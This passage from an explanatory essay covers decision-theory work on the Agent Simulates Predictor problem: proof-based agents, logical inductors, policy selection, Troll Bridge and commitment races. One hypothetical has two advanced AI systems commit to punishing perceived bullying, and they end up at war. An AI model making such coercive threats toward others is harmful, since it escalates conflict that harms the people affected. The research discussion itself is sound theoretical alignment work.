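The lemma has to change too. It now covers any statement φ built from statements of the form "every number has property P" with "and", "or" and "not". For each of these, ZFC proves that

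φ is true if and only if PA+Π₁ proves φ.

ZFC proves that PA+Π₁ is sound, so whatever PA+Π₁ proves is true. For the other direction, suppose φ is true. Each true statement of the form "every number has property P" is an axiom of PA+Π₁. If a statement of this form is false, some number lacks the property, and PA can refute the statement by checking that number. PA+Π₁ can then combine these facts into a proof of φ.

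The two outcomes stay the same. An agent with ZFC one-boxes against a predictor with PA+Π₁, and an agent with PA+Π₁ two-boxes against a predictor with ZFC. The trouble therefore arises when the predictor can prove that the agent's system is sound while the agent can compute everything the predictor does. It does not come from the value of N or from proofs that narrowly miss a limit. LaVictoire also notes a version at the other extreme, where both parties have limited searches and one limit is much higher than the other.

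The problem does not require different axioms either. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Demski sets it up with a logical inductor. The agent uses the inductor's prices on day n, while the predictor has time to compute only the prices of an earlier day. The predictor fills the box if the early price of one-boxing is at least, say, 95 cents. The agent can compute that price exactly, so it knows what the box holds. If it then compares expected payoffs at the later prices, it finds two-boxing better by $1,000. If it two-boxes every time, the early prices eventually reflect this, and the box stays empty.

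### Is two-boxing a mistake?

A commenter on LaVictoire's post pointed out that the agent's formal system does not prove that the predictor's is consistent, so one could argue that the agent is right to two-box. If ZFC were inconsistent, its proofs would not be evidence of what the agent does, and an agent that cannot rule this out has no reason to expect a full box if it one-boxes. Since it can prove that the box is empty, two-boxing gets it $1,000 instead of nothing.

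Giving the agent the missing axiom is not a simple way out. A reader of Slepnev's post called the predictor's extra axiom an unfair "epistemic advantage", but added that if each system had an axiom stating that the other is consistent, both would be inconsistent. To see why, let S and T be two formal systems that each prove the other consistent:

1. Suppose S had a contradiction. T could check it, since it is a finite proof, and so T would prove that S is inconsistent.
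2. T also proves that S is consistent, so T would be inconsistent too.
3. S can carry out this reasoning. It also proves that T is consistent, so it proves that S itself is consistent.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, S is inconsistent. The same argument applies to T.

Therefore, if both parties use formal systems whose proofs a machine can check, at most one of them can have this kind of assurance about the other.

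The version with oracles weakens the defence of two-boxing. Con(ZFC) is a Π₁ sentence, like Con(PA), so if it is true, it is an axiom of PA+Π₁, and the agent's system proves that ZFC is consistent. The argument about S and T does not apply here, because no machine can check proofs in PA+Π₁. The agent still two-boxes, because it has no proof that ZFC is right about its choice, and consistency does not guarantee this for an agent with an oracle. The defence can still be made, but it then depends on the agent's doubt about ZFC's soundness.

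The commenter who raised the defence was not satisfied with it either. They found it worrying that the agent's system proves "if the agent one-boxes, it gets $0" but not "if the agent one-boxes, it gets $1,000,000", and would have expected it to prove both or neither.

A formal system can prove both because it treats "if P, then Q" as false only when P is true and Q is false. When the agent two-boxes, "if the agent one-boxes, it gets $0" is therefore true, and so is the same statement with $1,000,000 or any other sum. None of these statements shows how an agent that really one-boxed would do. A system that proved both could not use them to rank the actions, but the agent's system proves only the one that counts against one-boxing.

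### Conditionals that make themselves true

*Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov, 2012) shows that a misleading conditional can arise even in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. Suppose a short program fills the opaque box by running the agent and checking its choice. The program's code implies that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000. But if the agent two-boxes, the statement "if the agent one-boxes, it gets $0" is also true, because its condition is false. An agent that searched proofs in a contrived order might find a proof of this statement first. It would then two-box, which would make the statement true.

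Nesov prevents this by having the agent look for proofs about its own choice and do the opposite of what they show. Suppose the proofs of the two sensible conditionals have at most L symbols. If the misleading conditional had an equally short proof, combining it with the sensible proof about one-boxing would show that one-boxing yields both $0 and $1,000,000. This contradiction would prove, in little more than 2L symbols, that the agent does not one-box. An agent that checks for proofs of that length would then one-box, making that conclusion false. A sound system proves nothing false, so it has no misleading proof that short, and the agent finds the sensible conditionals first.

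A reader objected that the length of the check is part of the agent's code, so a longer check might also lengthen the sensible proofs. Nesov agreed that this could happen and said that L must be an upper bound that still holds when the check is included in the agent.

The check does not help an agent that simulates its predictor. From the empty box, the agent's system proves the misleading conditional "one-boxing yields $0", and it has no proof that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 to contradict it. Nesov attributes the difficulty to the forecast being the same under either hypothetical action. To choose well, an agent has to compare different outcomes, but here it can prove only one forecast. A remedy would therefore have to prevent the agent from working out the forecast before it chooses.

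### Does the problem contradict itself?

Some readers of Slepnev's post thought the problem made no sense. One objected that it "assumes that the predictor both does and does not predict correctly". To work out what the predictor does, we assume it foresees the agent's choice, but to work out what the agent does, we assume the simulated predictor behaves the same way whatever the agent chooses.

These assumptions are compatible. The predictor forecasts two-boxing and the agent two-boxes, so the forecast is correct. The predictor is a deterministic program, so its output is fixed, and the agent can prove what that output is. A contradiction would arise only if the agent one-boxed after a proof that it would not. LaVictoire's model shows that the description is coherent, since it specifies both parties exactly and each reaches a decision.

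Drescher's agent has no moment of choice before its simulation, because its rule is to calculate first and decide afterwards. The predictor bases its forecast on that rule. Another reader argued that the simulation should make no difference, because if the agent has not yet made up its mind, running the predictor cannot reveal a settled choice, and if it has, the real decision came earlier, when the agent faced an ordinary Newcomb's problem. This is a reasonable account of what the agent ought to have done, but it does not describe how Drescher's agent decides.

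One reader raised a more technical objection, that the problem is ill-posed because Drescher's predictor reasons about the agent's decision theory. In the reader's scheme, a strategy specifies a decision for every possible observation, and a decision theory produces a strategy from a description of the world and a set of preferences. The world takes in a strategy and returns an outcome. The predictor is part of the world, so it may simulate the strategy but not the decision theory that produced it.

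Programs that read each other's code do not have to obey this restriction, so the objection shows that the problem falls outside a class in which the agent's payoff depends only on its strategy, not that the problem is impossible.

A fourth reader complained that the problem does not specify what happens if the predictor finds no proof, and thought the predictor would find none if the agent simulated it. In LaVictoire's version, the predictor leaves the box empty if it finds no proof. The reader's expectation was wrong for LaVictoire's agent, because there is a short proof that the agent two-boxes.

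### Is the problem fair?

The complaint that a predictor treats some agents unfairly is older than Drescher's problem. *Functional Decision Theory* cites the philosopher James Joyce, who in 1999 defended two-boxing on the ground that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. Chris Leong took up the question for Drescher's version in *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?*

No algorithm can do well on every problem, because a problem can punish every agent that doesn't choose by alphabetical order, even one that makes the same choice for another reason. As Leong recounts, *Functional Decision Theory* counts Newcomb's problem as fair because the prediction depends only on the agent's decision, not on how the agent reaches it. Leong accepts this but doubts that it holds when the predictor has limited computing power, since such a predictor may get an agent wrong if the agent's algorithm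 is too complex. Two agents can then make the same choice and receive different payoffs. For example, if the predictor leaves the box empty for any code it cannot analyse, some one-boxers will find the box full and others will find it empty.

One person who answered Leong's question proposed calling a problem fair if it captures some aspect of a real one. They thought Drescher's problem came from a bargaining game in which a human and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, both get nothing. The agent uses updateless decision theory and can fully simulate the human.

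The human does not know how the agent works but has heard that it is a very powerful predictor, so the human writes 9, expecting the agent to foresee this and write 1. Against a 9, the agent gets $1 for writing 1 and nothing for writing anything else, so it writes 1. The human gets $9 and the agent only $1, even though the agent is the stronger predictor. As in Drescher's problem, the weaker party reasons in general terms, and the stronger one calculates what the weaker has done and chooses the best response.

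Leong replied that life with other agents is often unfair. In some games, the other players have a reason to get rid of anyone who becomes too rational. He wanted a class of problems on which a single algorithm could get the best result every time, and he suspected that doing well on problems like Drescher's would mean doing badly on others.

The other side saw no need for such a trade-off, because a decision theory that does well on Drescher's problem could be combined with one that does well elsewhere. The combined theory would identify the problem and then apply whichever of the two suits it. This works only if the choice between theories is easy to predict, because the predictor has to forecast the whole program, including the part that identifies the problem. If that part takes a trillion steps and its result has no short proof, a predictor limited to a million steps may not recognise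 the agent as a one-boxer.

Another answerer had defined three basically equivalent classes of fair problems for updateless decision theory: single-player games, programs with an oracle that tells them whether other programs stop, and formulas in provability logic, the logic of statements about what a system can prove. Drescher's problem fits none of them. The answerer agreed with Leong that the problem does not seem fair in spirit, but had found no suitable class for ordinary programs without oracles and considered the question open.

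Another way to make the problem fair is to repeat it over many rounds, with a logical inductor as the predictor and both parties able to compute what happened in every earlier round. If the agent follows a consistent policy, the inductor eventually learns it, whatever the agent's code looks like. Only the policy then affects the payoff, as *Functional Decision Theory* requires. But this holds only in the long run, and there is no general limit on how long a logical inductor takes to learn. In a single round, or in the early rounds of a series, two agents with the same policy may still receive different payoffs because one's code is easier to predict.

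## Can an agent gain by deciding early enough to be predicted?

Drescher's agent leaves with $1,000 because its rule is to calculate first and decide afterwards, and the predictor can foresee that it will take both boxes. An agent with the same computing power could instead settle on one-boxing while its computation is still short enough for the predictor to follow, and the predictor would fill the box. The hard part is designing a program that decides early when that gives a better result and thinks longer when that does. A program that always stopped early would waste its computing power on every other problem.

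### A predictor that gives up after N steps

Slepnev, who gave Wei Dai much of the credit, studied a simple version he called the limited predictor problem. The predictor runs the agent for N steps and learns its choice if it finishes. Otherwise, the predictor assumes the agent will two-box and leaves the opaque box empty.

A program that immediately outputs "one-box" gets the million. But Slepnev wanted a general program that reads the code of a decision problem and works out which action has the highest payoff. Such a program needs time to find a proof, and here that time can change the payoff, so his agent reasons about its own running time. Let g(L) be the largest total number of steps the agent can take if its first search ends with proofs of L symbols.

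1. For L = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the agent searches all proofs of up to L symbols for statements of the form "if I finish within g(L) steps and take this action, I get this much". It stops when it has such a statement for each action.
2. It searches longer proofs, up to a length f(L), for one showing that it will not take some action if it finishes in time. If it finds one, it takes that action. This is Nesov's safeguard against misleading conditionals.
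3. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest proven payoff.

If N exceeds g(L), an agent that finishes within g(L) steps also finishes within the predictor's run, so the forecast is correct. One-boxing then yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000. The agent finds the proofs of these two facts and one-boxes, provided that N exceeds g(L) for L equal to the length of those proofs.

This condition is very hard to meet. Suppose the proofs take 5,000 symbols from an alphabet of 100 characters, and f(L) is 10^L. The second search then covers about 10^(2 × 10^5000) strings. A predictor with N = 10^(10^(10^10)) has enough steps to follow the agent, and the definition of N is short enough to fit into the proofs, but a trillion steps would be far too few. Slepnev's result therefore shows that such an agent is possible, but it doesn't cover any budget that a physical computer could have.

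A large N is not always enough either. Slepnev had hoped to solve the problem for every N above some bound, but found that this fails when N is algorithmically random, meaning that no description of N is much shorter than its digits. Suppose N is a random number with 1,000 binary digits. The predictor's code has to contain N, and a proof about the payoffs has to quote that code, so the proof has more than 1,000 binary digits. There are 2^1000 strings of 1,000 digits, which is more than N. An agent that goes through the strings one by one takes more than N steps to reach the proof, and by then the predictor has stopped. A larger random N does not help, because each extra digit doubles both N and the number of strings to search.

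Most numbers are of this kind. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of 1,000 binary digits have a description more than 10 digits shorter. But the obstacle applies only to agents that search blindly. A person who reads the predictor's code can see, without going through 2^1000 strings, that a quick one-boxer gets the million, and a program with good rules for finding proofs might do the same.

An oracle for proofs also removes the obstacle. Slepnev considered an agent that leaves all its searching to an oracle that answers instantly, and a predictor that can run this agent, including its oracle calls. The agent takes only a few steps itself, so it can prove that it will finish in time, and it one-boxes if N is above a modest bound.

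### Proving that it is time to stop

In the limited predictor problem, giving the same answer sooner never hurts, and the agent can see the predictor's limit. Demski considered a harder case in a comment on *Predictable Exploration*. The predictor has T₁ steps to search for a proof in PA plus Con(PA) that the agent one-boxes, and it fills the box only if it finds one. The agent reasons in PA and has T₂ steps, where T₂ is much larger than T₁.

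If the agent uses only T₀ of its steps, where T₀ is much smaller than T₁ but large enough to find some interesting proofs, then PA has a relatively short step-by-step proof of what the agent chooses. If the predictor can find that proof, the agent can reason that one-boxing will make a short proof of one-boxing available, and so yields $1,000,000. The agent does not need to know whether PA plus Con(PA) is sound, only that the predictor will find this particular proof. It will find no proof of a higher payoff within T₀ steps, so it one-boxes and gets the $1,000,000.

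This agent succeeds because its designer fixed T₀ in advance. If its next task is to factor a large number for a prize, it will stop just as early and fail. Demski wanted an agent that could decide for itself when to stop. It would have to reason roughly as follows: "If I one-box now, the predictor will be able to prove it, and I get the million. If I wait, the predictor will not be able to prove what I do, so I get at most the small prize." For this to work, two things must be true at the same proof length:

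1. The agent can prove that it is still early enough for the predictor to prove its choice.
2. The agent can prove that the predictor reaches no false conclusion within its limit, and so never fills the box for an agent that two-boxes.

The agent with a fixed T₀ does not need the second proof because it cannot choose to wait. An agent that compares stopping with waiting must put an upper bound on the payoff from waiting. Without the second proof, it cannot rule out thinking longer, two-boxing and still getting the million.

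The second proof is likely to be long. Unless the agent has already established what it will choose, it must prove in PA alone that PA plus Con(PA) has no proof of a contradiction short enough for the predictor to find. If logicians are right that PA has no polynomial-length proofs of this kind, then by the time the agent can prove that the predictor is reliable, it will have computed for far too long to be predictable.

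Demski's own reason is the bounded version of Löb's theorem. If PA had a short enough proof of "if the predictor proves that the agent one-boxes, then it does", PA would also have a short proof that the agent one-boxes. The same goes for two-boxing. An agent that could prove both if-then statements early could therefore prove that it takes both actions, which is impossible if PA is consistent. Demski concluded that a proof length meeting both conditions is "very unlikely" to exist, but he did not prove that none exists.

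### Choosing a policy from early prices

Demski thought that a logical inductor could do what the proof search cannot. Its early prices can assign a high probability to the predictor being right without a proof that the predictor's axioms are consistent, because an inductor learns to rely on the short-run conclusions of stronger systems. The agent then needs only a day on which its prices already reflect how the forecast depends on its policy but do not yet reveal the forecast. He thought such a day was quite likely to exist.

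The method has two stages. Let Pₙ be the inductor's prices on day n, and let f(n) be a much earlier day. A policy π is a program that takes Pₙ and returns an action.

1. On day f(n), the agent picks the policy π for which the early prices give the highest expected payoff, given that it picks π.
2. On day n, it takes the action π(Pₙ).

So the agent still does all its thinking, but a short early computation determines how it will use the results. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem it can choose between two policies: one-box whatever it later finds out, or compute the forecast and then take whichever action pays more. If the predictor has time to repeat the early computation, it will know which policy the agent has picked, and will fill the box only for the first. Once the early prices reflect this, the agent picks the first policy and gets the million. By day n it can compute that the box is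 full, but it still one-boxes, as its policy requires.

The best policy depends on the predictor's rule. Demski noted that against the predictor with a 95% cutoff, the agent could one-box with a probability just above the cutoff, such as 96%. That pays $1,000,040 on average, $40 more than always one-boxing. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to the probability of one-boxing, the agent does best to one-box every time, because each percentage point adds $10,000 to the opaque box.

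The early prices still have to become accurate about policies that the agent rarely uses. A common remedy is exploration, in which the agent occasionally acts at random to learn what an action yields. But *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* points out that choosing an action at random can make it less predictable. Suppose the agent normally two-boxes, but one-boxes in one round out of a thousand, and the predictor cannot tell which round it will be. The predictor forecasts two-boxing every time, so the box is empty whenever the agent one-boxes. The agent learns that one-boxing pays nothing and two-boxing pays $1,000.

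*An environment for studying counterfactuals* describes early exploration as a better method. An early stage of the inductor determines when to explore. A predictor that can run this stage foresees each trial of one-boxing and fills the box, so the agent learns what predictable one-boxing is worth. *Predictable Exploration* adds that the agent should try whole policies rather than single actions. An agent that explores by predictably cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma mostly learns that others take advantage of it. If it instead predictably tries a policy of cooperating slightly more often than it expects the other player to, the other player has a reason to cooperate too.

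### How early is early enough?

Demski called policy selection "a dirty trick" because its success depends on a well-chosen f, and his results do not show how to choose one. Suppose that on day n of the agent's inductor, the predictor uses the prices of day n^(1/3), so on day 1,000,000 it uses those of day 100. If f(n) is the square root of n, the agent chooses its policy on day 1,000, when it can already compute the forecast, and the old problem returns. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, the agent chooses on day 20, early enough for the predictor to predict that choice.

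But prices on day 20 may be nonsense. If they only become sensible on day 100, an agent with the logarithmic rule has to run its own inductor until day 2^100, or about day 10^30, before it chooses well. With the square-root rule, day 10,000 would be enough. A slower-growing f lets the agent cope with weaker predictors, but it also makes the agent take longer to start choosing sensibly.

Demski found the same trade-off in a problem called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, but once the agent has seen tails, paying just loses it $100. The "coin" can also be the parity of a late digit of π, which the agent can eventually compute. An agent using policy selection learns to pay if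 the digit is too hard to compute by day f(n). To pay on easier digits too, it must choose its policy earlier, and Demski accepted that it then has to take "crazier possibilities" seriously.

In another of his examples, the agent learns too soon that it exists. A creator runs the agent only if it will predictably plant flowers, which the agent would rather not do but prefers to never existing. If the agent picks its policy before it knows that it exists, it will plant the flowers. If it already knows this from its axioms or its senses, the early stage cannot help.

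Richard Ngo asked whether the agent could use a still earlier stage to decide how to use the early one. Martín Soto replied that adding stages gives more protection against learning too much, but gives more control to a selector that makes sillier choices. He argued that no general solution can exist, because prices are chaotic when they contain too little information, and the agent would have to know in advance which information it wants to do without. He thought one could only look for an f that works well for the problems an agent is likely to meet. Stuart Armstrong suggested looking for predictors and muggings at the very start and deciding immediately. Demski answered that the inductor's first beliefs would be too poor to detect them.

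Nevertheless, an agent has a reason to lean towards deciding early. A commenter on *Predictable Exploration* pointed out that an agent that decides early can choose to postpone the decision, whereas one that decides late cannot go back and decide earlier. Another commenter pointed out that an early choice need not make the agent's action predictable. In a game where the opponent wins by guessing the agent's move, the agent can predictably choose a policy of being unpredictable.

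Demski also described a problem, Troll Bridge, that he thought policy selection fails for every f that keeps growing. The agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses as part of its exploration. If the agent could prove that crossing leads to an explosion, it would cross only when exploring, so crossing would lead to an explosion. By an argument like the one in Löb's theorem, the agent then concludes that crossing does lead to an explosion, and it avoids a bridge it could have crossed safely. A smaller f only delays this. Paul Christiano doubted the argument and suggested testing it on an inductor in which a trader with 90% of the wealth wants to cross. Demski expected the trader to lose its money as soon as the theorem prover found the proof, but agreed that somebody should check.

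### When two-boxing looks like evidence

Alex Mennen proposed another algorithm that also chooses early enough to be predicted. It estimates each action's payoff using probabilities for logical statements, so it can treat the consistency of the predictor's stronger axioms as probable instead of having to prove it.

A reader objected that the agent might still two-box. Suppose the agent expects the predictor to prove that the agent will one-box. To consider two-boxing, the agent must then suppose that the predictor has proved something false, which can happen only if the predictor's axioms are inconsistent. In that case the box would be full, and two-boxing would yield $1,001,000.

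Let q be the probability, given that the agent two-boxes, that the axioms are inconsistent and the box is full. Two-boxing then has an expected payoff of

1,000 + 1,000,000q dollars,

which exceeds $1,000,000 when q is above 0.999. The agent may consider the axioms almost certainly consistent and still have a q this high, because q depends on what would best explain an action that the agent does not expect to take. If the agent thinks it might two-box through an ordinary lapse, which the predictor would foresee, q stays low. If it is almost sure that it would never do so, an inconsistency becomes the likelier explanation, and two-boxing looks attractive. A predictor that can follow this reasoning will leave the box empty.

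Mennen had no proof that his algorithm avoids the error. He came to think the concern was more serious than he had first believed, because the algorithm seems to behave well only if the agent does not trust itself too much. But an agent that makes a series of decisions needs to trust itself. For example, it has little reason to save money for a purchase it doubts it will make. Mennen wanted to replace the conditional payoffs with a better account of what would happen if the agent acted differently, but he had no precise one to offer.

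His algorithm also needs changes if the agent must output a simulation of the predictor along with its choice of boxes. The simulation takes too long for the agent to finish its whole output early. Mennen suggested splitting the output so that the agent could choose boxes first and leave the simulation to a simpler subroutine, but he had only a rough idea of how the agent should find a suitable split.

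### Learning that long computations are expensive

Kosoy's agent learns from experience that some computations cost it money, so it does not need a built-in rule for when to decide. It can run any program while it considers its next move, and its hypotheses about the world may include effects of running a program. Kosoy calls this Turing reinforcement learning.

In her example, the agent repeatedly plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a predictor, which is much like playing Newcomb's problem repeatedly. At the start of each round, the predictor sees the agent's internal state and any random bits it will use, then simulates the agent. The simulation succeeds if the agent runs no program that needs more computation than the predictor can do. Otherwise the predictor may, for instance, assume the agent will defect, and defect too.

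The agent can learn the hypothesis "if I run no compute-heavy programs and cooperate, the predictor cooperates". The hypothesis is incomplete, because it does not cover what happens if the agent does anything else, but it guarantees the payoff for mutual cooperation, which is 2 points a round with the payoffs used earlier. If nobody can exploit the predictor, no other hypothesis guarantees more, so the agent comes to cooperate and avoid running compute-heavy programs.

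The agent may also learn exactly how the predictor's move depends on the agent's state, which amounts to simulating the predictor. Kosoy argued that this does no harm. This second hypothesis does not predict what state the agent will be in, so it guarantees only the 1 point for mutual defection.

Kosoy's agent needs many rounds to learn this, and it has to care about later rounds. Suppose the predictor in a repeated Newcomb's problem expects the agent to repeat its previous choice, and each round counts γ times as much to the agent as the one before. With the usual prizes, always one-boxing beats always two-boxing when γ is above 0.001. With $900,000 in the transparent box, γ has to be above 0.9. Kosoy thought an agent with a lower γ is right to two-box, because it prefers the immediate gain.

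Demski disagreed in cases where the predictor can recognise a one-boxer before the first round. One-boxing agents would then do better in that round, so impatience does not explain why an agent two-boxes. He also pointed out that in the last round, there are no future rounds to provide an incentive to one-box. If everyone knows which round is last, the incentive may also disappear in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

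He suggested that an agent could learn before it plays by spending the first part of its thinking time on smaller, randomly drawn problems of the same kind, treating each as a separate game. In some of these games, programs that decide early do better, and the agent could notice this and decide early in the real problem. But it might notice too late, after the predictor has made its forecast without being able to work out the agent's choice. Two-boxing would then probably be the best the agent could do.

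### Commitment races

Newcomb's predictor has no payoff of its own, so an agent that decides early gains at nobody's expense. In bargaining, the other side can also gain by deciding early. In the earlier game with numbers from 0 to 10, a player who is known to have settled on 9 leaves the other with at most $1, but if both have settled on 9, neither gets anything.

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the general danger for agents that choose only by expected consequences. Such an agent gives in to a credible commitment if resisting would be worse, and makes commitments itself if others are likely to give in. Each agent therefore wants to commit before it learns what the others have done. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both do so at once, they crash.

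Here, an agent commits "first" if it commits before working out the other agent's commitment, regardless of clock time. An agent with a great deal of computing power therefore risks learning too much before it commits, like the agent that simulates its predictor. But an agent that commits early to avoid this knows less about what it is committing to.

In Kokotajlo's example, two advanced AI systems each resolve, after a little thought, to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are standard formulas for fair division, but they can give different answers. Suppose two parties may divide $100, and the second can use at most $50. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives each $50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most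 it could have obtained, so the first gets $66.67 and the second $33.33. If the first party insists on $66.67 and the second on $50, their demands exceed the total by $16.67. Each regards its own demand as fair and the other's as bullying, so they end up at war.

He was unsure how serious the problem is. In a later discussion, he suggested an option between stopping early and learning everything, in which an agent keeps learning about most subjects but postpones detailed thought about what hostile agents might do. Another participant was not convinced that such defences are reliable, because other agents may also have committed to harsh demands for fear of losing bargaining power, and would carry out their threats even at a loss.

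### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that there is little time pressure in such races. An agent can think for as long as it likes about what to commit to, so long as it commits before it simulates the other side and its own thinking does not become too long for others to simulate. To limit the damage when commitments clash, the post adds a rule for punishment. Suppose each side claims 51% of a pie. It destroys anything above 49% that the other side takes, and then another half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. If x is the share each side is left with,

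x = 49 − ½(51 − x), so x = 47.

The two sides together lose 6% of the pie in a small clash. If the clash were larger, with each side claiming 60% and tolerating 40% under the same rule, each would keep only 20%, so together they would lose 60%.

Within days, the post's author reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its commitment and give in to anyone who had fixed an ultimatum before realising the exception would exist. The exception spares the agent some damaging fights, and it cannot encourage the people it covers, since they did not know about it. But if agents reason this way, those who fix extreme demands without much thought do better, and the race begins again. The author still thought the punishment rule could keep small clashes from growing.

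Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk are looking for safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave none of them worse off. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) mentions one that leaves no agent worse off than if it had fully conceded to the others' demands. An agent that waits too long may lose the chance to make a safe Pareto improvement if these changes are harder to bring about once another agent has moved. For example, an agent can adopt a surrogate goal, an extra aim for threats to target instead of what it really values. This arguably works only if the agent adopts the goal before making any other bargaining commitment. Deciding early might therefore help even agents that want to avoid a race.

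A comment on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* (2026) sketches a way to commit early without fixing the terms. Several agents sign a contract, a program they will allow to influence their decisions. Each chooses the contract according to its values, before anyone has worked out what it will require. The program then computes a joint policy from who has signed and what situations they are in, so most of the thinking happens after the agents sign. The comment gives no formal version, and an agent that signs before knowing the consequences still needs some reason to believe the contract will serve it well.
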